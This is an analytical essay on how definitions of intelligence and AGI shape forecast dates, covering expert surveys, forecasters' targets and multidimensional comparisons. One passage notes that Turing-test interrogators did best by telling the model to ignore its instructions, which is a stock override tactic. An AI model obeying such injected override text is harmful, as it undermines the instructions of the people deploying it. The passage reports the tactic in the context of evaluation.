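In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess soon mattered less in discussions of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already changed his mind: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't". Proudfoot connects this remark with Kasparov's 1997 defeat, but it appeared in a newspaper article in February 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match against him.

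Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives later examples of this pattern. Between 2015 and 2017, AlphaGo beat the best players of Go, a more complex game than chess. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it barely made the news. Pantsar (2025) notes in *Intelligence is not deception* that earlier reports of programs passing also had little effect, and proposes that communities, not a game of deception, should decide what to call intelligent. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one of two setups, but the test's designers didn't call it AGI.

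However, people can change their standard for machine intelligence only if they have already set one. Turing proposed one based on conversation, but it is less clear whether anyone had agreed to call a machine intelligent if it passed the bar exam.

Even if the standard for machine intelligence seems to rise steadily in public debate, that doesn't prove that anyone has changed their mind. Turing listed things that people said machines would never do, including learning from experience, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. If ten critics each picked one item from such a list and stuck to it, each would fall silent when a machine managed that item, and the remaining critics would all name things that machines still couldn't do. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a machine succeeds.

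### Status, learning or vagueness

Some people probably do change their minds about what counts as intelligent, and Hofstadter thinks they do so to keep humans special. According to Scientific American, he argues that once machines master an ability, these people downgrade it to a merely mechanical one. If he is right, the meaning of "intelligent" is a convention that people adjust to protect their status.

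In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published evidence of a related effect. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

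But the ratings were about being human, not about being intelligent. People can protect humans' special status by deciding that morality matters more than intelligence, and still call a machine intelligent. AI also doesn't always make people defend what is special about humans. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a newsletter post by a developmental psychologist, describes a study in which people who had encountered ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind was unique in its abilities, and even in its capacity to feel.

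Another explanation is that people learned something about the task. If a tourist in Tokyo speaks fluent Japanese, we assume years of study until we notice a translation device. We then stop treating fluent Japanese as proof of study, but we haven't changed what we mean by study. Similarly, someone who plays chess well can usually follow a story and plan a holiday. Deep Blue could do neither, so its success showed that chess doesn't require the broader ability people had associated with it. Hofstadter's remark about chess sounds like a discovery of this kind, though his general explanation is about status.

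The timing of objections to a test is some evidence of the motive behind them. People who object only after a machine passes may be protecting their status, but doubts about whether the test measures the right thing can come earlier. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. By the 1960s critics were also saying that human judges are too fallible. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), in which the Cambridge research centre CHIA summarises an article in *Science*, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Many of the doubts about GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test therefore long predate the model.

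Early objections can still have a motive. Turing suspected that many people found the idea of thinking machines too dreadful to accept, and that this feeling was strongest among intellectuals because they value thinking most. Rapaport observed that some experts are more sceptical than some non-experts. This would fit Turing's suspicion, but it fits the learning explanation equally well, because experts also know more about the models' weaknesses.

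Turing's 1948 remark suggests another cause: a machine seems less intelligent once people understand how it works. This explains attitudes to chess programs better than attitudes to language models, because even the companies that build language models can't fully explain or predict what the models do, yet many people still deny that the models think.

"Intelligent" may always have been a vague word. That would explain why people disagree about borderline machines, since they could reasonably classify them either way. But vagueness can't by itself explain a steady shift toward excluding machines, because it gives people no reason to exclude them more often than they include them. It may make the shift easier, because nobody can point to an exact line that someone has crossed.

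An experiment could test more directly whether people downgrade a task to protect human status or because they learn that it isn't a sign of broad ability. Researchers could choose a mental task that few people have opinions about, such as untangling drawings of knots. They would tell one group that a machine has mastered only this task, and another group that a machine has mastered it along with almost every other mental task. People protecting human status should downgrade the task at least as much in the second group, where the threat is greater, while people who value it as a sign of broad ability should downgrade it mainly in the first.

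On present evidence, learning seems to better explain why people stopped treating success at chess or the Turing test as proof of intelligence, though concern for status may have made them learn faster. If they were learning, the AI effect gives relativists little support, because people corrected their view of what shows intelligence but kept the same standard. If they were protecting their status, a relativist could say that the community had adopted a new standard, and a universalist could call the change prejudice.

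### Forecasts with a moving line

If the standard for intelligence keeps rising, whatever the reason, machines can take longer to meet it or never meet it. Suppose a machine scores 40 on some scale and gains 10 points a year, and the standard is 100. If the standard stays fixed, the machine will meet it in six years. If the standard rises by 5 points a year, the machine will take twelve years, and if it rises by 10, the machine will never meet it. A forecaster who means "intelligent by whatever standard people have at the time" therefore has to predict both people's opinions and the machine's progress.

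Forecasters can instead fix the standard when they make the forecast, as Turing did for the imitation game. He specified the length of the conversation, the kind of interrogator and the percentage of correct identifications, so we can say that his forecast for 2000 was wrong and that machines had met his standard by 2025.

Companies have sometimes left the threshold for AGI partly undefined even when a lot of money depended on it. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain rights until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration, according to Scientific American. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the panel would still have to decide which work counts and how well a machine must do it. Its members might decide differently in 2030 than they would have in 2025.

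A forecast about a test that involves people has to specify which people. Without the persona, both models met Turing's mark with the online workers but narrowly missed it with the students, who could ask about things like lunch spots on campus. Interrogators may also improve. In 2025, the most accurate were those who said something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. If everyone learned to do it, a model that had passed the test could later fail it.

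People can also lose interest in a fixed standard by the time a machine meets it, as they largely did with Turing's. Forecasters can reduce this risk by saying in advance what they think would follow from success, and sceptics can say which result would change their minds. Anyone may still decide afterwards that the test was poor and propose a harder one, but that shouldn't change the old forecast's score.

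## How far do forecast dates move when the definition changes?

Even when a forecaster fixes a standard in advance, small differences in its wording can go with very large differences in the date. The best-known example is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question covered every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

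### Every task and every occupation

The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, although the two questions are close in meaning. Both came with instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

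The survey randomly assigned people to one question or the other. 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and with groups that large, chance is very unlikely to have put most of the pessimists in one of them. *FAQ*, Grace's account of the survey's methods, reports that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so skipped questions are unlikely to explain the gap either. The gap must therefore come mostly from the difference between the two questions.

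The questions put to the two groups of respondents differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest that thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further off. They also suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or took automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

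The explanation about examples is plausible because a rule that covers every job is met only when machines can do the hardest one. Suppose there are ten jobs, and machines master one a year from 2030 to 2038 but need until 2100 for the last. Someone who pictures a typical job will predict the 2030s, while someone who has just thought of the hardest one will predict 2100. Another result from the survey fits this explanation. Respondents expected AI to have a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. That is three years later than their date for every task, which ought to include this one. But the difference is small and only around 250 people answered, so this is only weak evidence.

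Dates also moved when the definition stayed the same but the question was asked differently. Some respondents named the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task, and they put the 50% point 17 years away. Others gave the chance of machines doing so within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

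The 69-year gap mainly shows how unstable the answers are, since the two definitions seem too similar to explain such a large difference. It doesn't measure how much a stricter definition delays the date, because neither definition is clearly stricter. To find the cause, researchers could vary one feature at a time, for instance by having people estimate dates for the four occupations before they answer the question about tasks. If the date for tasks then moved towards 2116, the occupation examples would be responsible.

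The gap has appeared in every survey of the series:

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 forecast for occupations, 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2024 results come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected these answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they can't reflect events in the nearly two years in between. The organisers also think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used for sampling.

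AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the surveys' earlier dates, for tasks, had been reported far more widely than the later ones, for occupations, and it combined the two into a single estimate. A combined estimate prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it also hides the inconsistency between the two, which is probably the surveys' most useful finding about such forecasts.

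### Targets that differ more

Other definitions differ in substance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, collects the ones that forecasters use, including these:

| Target | What machines must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level |
| HLMI, in one of its wordings | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human |
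| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best professionals |
| Recursive self-improvement | All or nearly all of the research that improves AI |
| Transformative AI | Change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

Some of these targets have a fixed order. A machine that matches the best lawyers also matches typical ones, so for desk work, machines can't match the best professionals before they match typical ones. A forecaster who reversed this order would be making a mistake, whatever the facts about AI.

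Machines could reach other targets in either order. They could transform the economy by doing mediocre work very cheaply, long before they matched the best professionals at everything, or they could match those professionals but stay inside the company that built them. The review therefore separates the year a capability first exists from the year people widely use it and the year it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster than electric motors.

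Loosening a definition slightly can move the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also used the initials HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines would reach it when they could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. In the ten-job example, requiring nine jobs instead of all ten brings the date forward from 2100 to 2038. Naming the year 2019 also stops the standard from rising as workers get better tools.

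Even experts can get the definitions wrong. One passage in the RAND review says the 2023 survey used the much easier definition of HLMI, on which machines do most professions as well as a typical human. A reader could conclude that researchers expected only this by 2047, but the survey asked about every task. The review's summary also says that the date for occupations requires economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents had misread the question in the same way.

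### Criteria that someone can check

People who run forecasting contests need to be able to say afterwards who was right, so they write their criteria in more detail. One example is a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, together with superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available AI system that would meet two conditions:

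- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date for it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

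The "if" makes the date sound earlier than it is. An 80% chance of the event, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, is only 40%. The experts also put a 75% chance on 2065 in the conditional case, which makes 60% overall. The year with an even chance would therefore be somewhere between the two, probably in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the figures are medians of separate answers.)

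In most respects, this target is easier than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. It leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. It is harder in that it specifies the 90th percentile and requires a majority of the panel to agree. An easier target would normally get an earlier date, but this one got 2050, compared with 2042 in the latest survey. The difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was asked.

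The question "Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?" on the forecasting site Metaculus tests quite different skills. A machine competes in an exam against graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. In a discussion of the online post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, one commenter with a physics degree from a leading research university was not at all confident of passing. An excellent nurse or diplomat would probably fail. A machine could win by doing well in exams in three sciences without showing that it could do a week's work in an office, which the panel's question requires. Neither question tests skills such as fixing a roof or bringing up a child.

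Metaculus also has questions about the arrival of AGI, for which the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to the RAND review. The criteria for these questions are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. The review argues that forecasting platforms tend to produce early dates because checkable criteria are narrower and therefore easier to meet. That is usually true for machines, but most people could not meet the narrow criteria in the parity question.

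### Dates from late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The machine must first pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system must then search for months without finding a weakness.

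Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in September 2026 he was still comfortable with that forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years later. This gap measures the effect of a definition on a forecast date better than the gap in the surveys does, because the same person, with the same beliefs about AI, is predicting dates for two clearly different targets.

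Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a standard much like Legg's full AGI. In January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). It would need to be able to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and it would also need physical skill. He thought this was five to ten years away. By October he had cut the estimate to two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

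Hassabis has also proposed training a machine only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The result would be easy to check because physicists know the answer, but running the test fairly would be harder. Any later physics in the training text would spoil the test, and a machine might fail simply because there is much less text from before 1911 to learn from. The test is also an extremely high standard for human-level intelligence, since hardly any of the physicists alive in 1911 could have met it.

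Other forecasters have chosen a single occupation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) ask when a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. When AI researchers in the 2023 survey named jobs likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, which would include their own.

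| Who made the forecast | What machines must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Legg, September 2026 | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Everything human minds can do | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | Meet the site's own criteria for AGI | About 2033 |
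| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2098 |

The forecast dates don't get later as the targets get harder. Hassabis expects a machine with every ability of the human mind, including Einstein's, about twenty years before the panel expects one that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work. The first machine could also do what the second does, so the definitions can't explain the gap. The forecasters must disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

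### One system, several verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people could try the same system and read the same results. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of the AGI era and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society noted that neither of them had specified a definition, test or threshold. No test was generally accepted, so it compared Astra with the many that researchers had proposed. Astra's scores varied widely, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The same scores could lead someone who cares most about mathematics to call Astra superhuman and someone who wants to hand over an office job to call it unfinished.

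CNA reported that Legg called the announcements premature. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, three other researchers gave Musser different answers, and none agreed with Huang without qualification.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models were general even though they weren't very good. On this view, Astra improves on earlier AGI systems but isn't the first.

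Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, says that today's systems aren't AGI. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from much less reading, whereas current models need the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had been using Astra and found that everything it did he could do himself, though more slowly. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

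Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang with criteria he had already published. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Under this rule, 56 different combinations of successes would pass, and two machines could both pass with only six successes in common. But Marcus and Brundage set these criteria in advance, so Marcus can't easily be accused of inventing a requirement because Astra had done well.

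### Standards and facts

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to imagine that both sides knew everything the machine can do. If they would still disagree about whether it is AGI, they have different standards. Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably still disagree. Both know that language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but only Bach thinks this disqualifies them.

Marcus and Hassabis forecast different dates even though Marcus says he shares the definition Hassabis gave in January. Marcus expects no AGI this decade, while Hassabis now expects it by 2029. If they read the definition in the same way, they disagree about what machines will be able to do, and they can find out who was right by waiting. Hassabis's dates also moved by three to seven years between January and October. He may have relaxed his definition in that time, but he attributes some of his confidence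 to progress with AI agents. He has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may not be purely forecasts.

Goertzel's complaint is harder to classify. Whether Astra can do anything he can't is a question of fact, but two people could examine the same work and disagree about whether it was creative.

In October 2026 a small survey by the publication Cybernews gave 103 researchers the same definition: AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible. The shared definition didn't produce agreement,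 but "a wide range" and "a well-trained person" still leave room for different standards, particularly among people judging whether existing systems qualify.

Forecasters still disagree when the criterion is much sharper. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. This criterion leaves little room for rival ideas of intelligence, so the nine-year spread must mostly reflect disagreement about facts. All three groups expected that, at the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would take an expert three to four hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had reached three hours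 and six minutes.

Hardly anyone disputes what counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, but forecasts of when AI will solve one have still varied widely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the 50% date for solving problems like these at about 2050. According to the RAND review, a quarter of experts in 2025 gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 24 years before the researchers' 50% date.

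The RAND review similarly concludes that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still expect very different dates. Better definitions would let forecasters find out which of them was right, but wouldn't make them agree beforehand.

### How much of the spread is cultural?

Very little of this spread can be cultural in the sense that relativists about intelligence have in mind. Culture can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so both groups had a similar mix of people. The individual forecasters also disagree, even though most of them share the professional culture of AI research and technology companies. Legg and Hassabis founded a company together, and Agüera y Arcas works for the company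 that owns it.

The surveys contain one difference by region. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Grace notes that these researchers were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. But everyone had the same definition, and it was about doing tasks better and more cheaply, not about what deserves to be called intelligent. The researchers from Asia may have been more optimistic about technology, or differed in age or type of work. The 11-year difference is also smaller than the 17-year difference that came from asking for probabilities instead of years.

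Culture may still matter, because choices that all the forecasters share don't appear as differences between their dates. Several of the definitions count only economically valuable work, which excludes looking after one's own grandmother or settling a neighbour's quarrel without pay. Hassabis's examples of the highest human creativity included Einstein, Picasso and Mozart. Nobody seems to have asked Luo or Chewa villagers when they expect a machine to have *rieko* or *nzelu*, or asked AI researchers to forecast by those standards.

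Changing the definition could move the dates earlier or later. Chewa villagers judged *nzelu* partly by whether an adult could send a child to do a job, and a machine might become reliable enough for errands long before it could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911. If the villagers also required a sense of responsibility towards other people, as *tumikila* does, they might wait much longer than Hassabis, or decide that no machine could have it.

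## Can a surpassing date mean anything if standards of intelligence differ?

Forecasters' dates run from 2027 to 2098, depending partly on the target, and Luo or Chewa villagers would probably set different targets again. A sceptic may conclude that such dates are meaningless:

1. One mind can be more intelligent than another only by some standard.
2. Communities have different standards of intelligence, and no neutral standard decides between them.
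3. So there is no fact about when machines will surpass human intelligence.
4. So a forecast that names a date for this has no meaning.

A universalist will reject the second premise, but recent writing on AI offers it some support. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), for example, concludes that "human-level" intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold.

The argument fails even if its premise is true. European meteorologists start winter on 1 December, many calendars start it at the solstice about three weeks later, and in Australia it starts in June. No neutral standard settles which date is correct, yet "the lake will freeze before winter starts" is a meaningful forecast once we know which calendar the speaker uses. In the same way, the premise implies that there is no fact about when machines surpass people until someone chooses a standard, but not that there is none afterwards.

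The sceptic is right only about forecasts that never specify a standard, because the forecaster can pick a convenient one later.

### Naming the standard

The simplest remedy is to name a standard in advance, as Turing did for the imitation game. Two people could bet on the year a system first scores 95 out of 100 on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, even if one thinks the scale's ten abilities make up intelligence and the other thinks they are the abilities American universities reward.

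A straight line through the published scores, 27 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 57 for GPT-5 in 2025, would reach 100 before 2030. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories, at retrieving them or on speed, so the same method gives no date for those three abilities. Although two models are too little evidence for a serious forecast, they show that a standard that lets strengths offset weaknesses can give an early date even when a standard that requires every ability gives none.

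A forecast based on one standard of intelligence can still inform people who hold a similar standard. The sceptic may object that people wanted to know when machines would be more intelligent, not when they would do well on one list, and the forecaster does give up making an unqualified claim about intelligence. But a Danish parent can learn something from a film's Swedish age rating without accepting that Swedish censors know the true age at which children can watch it. The parent would just want to know how far Danish ideas differ and how much that would change the rating.

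### A range of dates

An invented machine shows how much a date can change with the weights. People score 100 on each of three abilities:

| | Abstract problems | Practical skill | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine now | 110 | 80 | 60 |
| Machine's gain per year | 10 | 10 | 5 |

One community gives these abilities weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. By its standard, the machine scores 99 today and gains 9.5 points a year, so it passes people in less than six weeks. Another community uses weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. By that standard, the machine scores 71 and gains 7 points a year, so it passes people in about 4.1 years.

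If the weights are *a* for abstract problems, *p* for practical skill and *s* for social judgement, and add up to 1, the number of years until the machine draws level is

*t* = (20*p* + 40*s* − 10*a*) / (10*a* + 10*p* + 5*s*)

With equal weights, the machine draws level with people in two years. With all the weight on abstract problems, the result is −1, meaning it drew level a year ago if it was already improving at the same rate. With all the weight on social judgement, it takes eight years, the longest any weighting gives. By year 8 the machine scores 190, 160 and 100, so it matches people on social judgement and beats them on the other two abilities. Every community that gives some weight to each ability then puts it ahead.

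Relativism about weights therefore produces a range of dates rather than none. Two years ago, on the same assumptions, the machine scored 90, 60 and 50, and every community would have put people ahead. The weights matter only during the nine years between the earliest and latest dates. Even a little agreement shortens that period. For instance, if all the communities accept that each ability deserves at least a tenth of the weight, the latest possible date is five and a half years from now instead of eight.

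In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden examine this kind of comparison using the example of health. Suppose Bill has strong bones and muscles but a mediocre heart, and Suzy's bones and muscles are somewhat weaker than his. Bill is healthier if Suzy's heart is also worse than his, but Suzy is healthier if her heart is far better. If her heart improves in small steps, there is no exact step at which she overtakes him, because there are several acceptable ways of combining the two kinds of health. They argue that "healthier" is often vague for this reason, but not meaningless.

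On one view, it would be indeterminate during the disputed years whether the machine was more intelligent than people. A relativist would say that each community has its own exact date. The two views differ on what "more intelligent" means, but they give the same range of dates if they allow the same weights for different abilities.

Averaging the range into a single date introduces another standard that someone has to choose. The average of the two communities' dates is 2.1 years, when the first community would say that the machine had been ahead for two years and the second would say that it needed another two. Fourati similarly averages over rules for combining scores. His measure covers every rule from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. But he had to decide where the range of rules should end, and including stricter ones would have lowered both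 scores.

Dominance also avoids this choice, as long as the rule never lowers a system's score for getting better at something. The strictest rule Fourati mentions scores a system only on its weakest ability, and even under that rule the machine catches up with people in year 8.

### Strange intelligence

The invented machine has uneven abilities, as real AI systems do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this unevenness makes it impossible to rank minds on a single scale. They call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman feats with mistakes that few people would make.

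Like Legg and Hutter, they treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they deny that anyone can list and weight them all without making arbitrary choices. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they write, another model that is about equally plausible will give it a very different score. The same problem arose with the choice of reference machine.

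They also point out that human abilities are narrow. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and we can't detect electric fields in water. It would be unfair to leave a chatbot's server in a desert without power and call the chatbot stupid, just as it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by how well we manage in the sea.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, had drawn a stronger conclusion in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the mistaken idea that evolution is a ladder with people at the top. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he argues, and a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand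 acorns.

A machine could still be smarter than people, even by Kelly's strict standard, if it exceeded them in all the relevant dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this reply, the dominance argument, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). It also answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about rival models. Two models that cover the same abilities may give a dominant machine very different scores, but both will put it ahead of people.

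Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will do everything better than people. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although some machines can outrun us and others can lift more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from AI. They may be right, but anyone who forecasts that no such machine will exist has accepted that the idea of one makes sense.

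Kelly bases his prediction on the claim that designers always face trade-offs, so a general tool can't match specialised ones. This is true of tools made with the same resources and technology. But a modern phone, though a compromise, is a better camera, calculator and music player than many of the separate devices people bought in 1990. Human minds are compromises too, so trade-offs don't prevent a machine with far more resources from surpassing us. Kelly concedes at the end of his essay that he could be wrong, and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

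The evidence for continuing unevenness is stronger than the argument from trade-offs. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reviews earlier research in which larger models sometimes did worse at particular tasks, and in which accuracy collapsed once problems passed a certain complexity. The invented machine's steady gains are therefore unrealistic. A real machine could lead in everything for a while, then lose its lead in one ability when its makers changed its training.

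An AI with uneven abilities can surpass people without first going through a human-level stage. People often expect that stage to come first. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that we may be caught off guard if we wait for AI to behave just like us. There is a date by which the invented machine has surpassed people on every ability, but it never resembles them. After two years, when its practical skill reaches 100, it scores 130 on abstract problems and 70 on social judgement.

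Dominance is also a very demanding test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, since people also fall for optical illusions. But a single ability in which people still lead rules out dominance. A surpassing date based on dominance may therefore come after most people already think machines have surpassed us.

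### Where the agreement runs out

All the communities in the example agreed on the three abilities and on the scores. Real communities might not.

Suppose a community adds a fourth ability, finding the way home without a map, at which the machine scores 20 and gains 2 points a year. The machine would then need 40 years instead of eight to dominate people. If the first community gave the new ability half the weight and divided the other half among the original three in the same proportions as before, its surpassing date would move from six weeks away to about seven years away. Adding abilities can never make dominance come sooner, and it makes dominance impossible if the machine can't improve at an added ability where it trails people.

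Dividing an ability into parts can have the same effect. A score of 110 for abstract problems might be an average of 130 for algebra and 90 for puzzles about shapes, in which case the machine doesn't yet lead in every kind of abstract problem.

Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits, so by this test people haven't surpassed chimpanzees either. He avoids this problem by requiring a machine to lead only in the "relevant" dimensions. People then don't have to agree on how much each relevant ability counts, but they still have to agree on which abilities are relevant.

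Communities may also agree on the list but score the same performance differently, as Americans and the Luo might when someone politely corrects an elder. A machine could still dominate by learning to behave differently in Boston and in Kenya. We could then list judgement by American standards and judgement by Luo standards as two abilities, and ask when a machine will lead in both. The method fails only if a single performance has to satisfy both communities and they want opposite things, for instance if one values a quick answer in itself and the other a slow one.

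The size of the units is another problem. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* uses democracy as an example of a concept with many dimensions. How democratic a country is depends partly on whether it holds elections, which is yes or no, and partly on voter turnout, which is a percentage. Social judgement may be even harder to measure. Judges might agree that one person shows more of it than another but not on how much more, and then there would be no reason to give the machine a 60 rather than some other number.

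Suppose a different psychologist measures social judgement on a compressed scale, where people still score 100 but the machine starts at 90 and gains 1.25 points a year. The machine still draws level in social judgement after eight years. But the date for the second community, which gives social judgement most of the weight, falls from 4.1 years to about 2.3, though neither the machine nor the weights have changed. Dominance is more robust than a weighted date because judges need to agree only on who is ahead in each ability.

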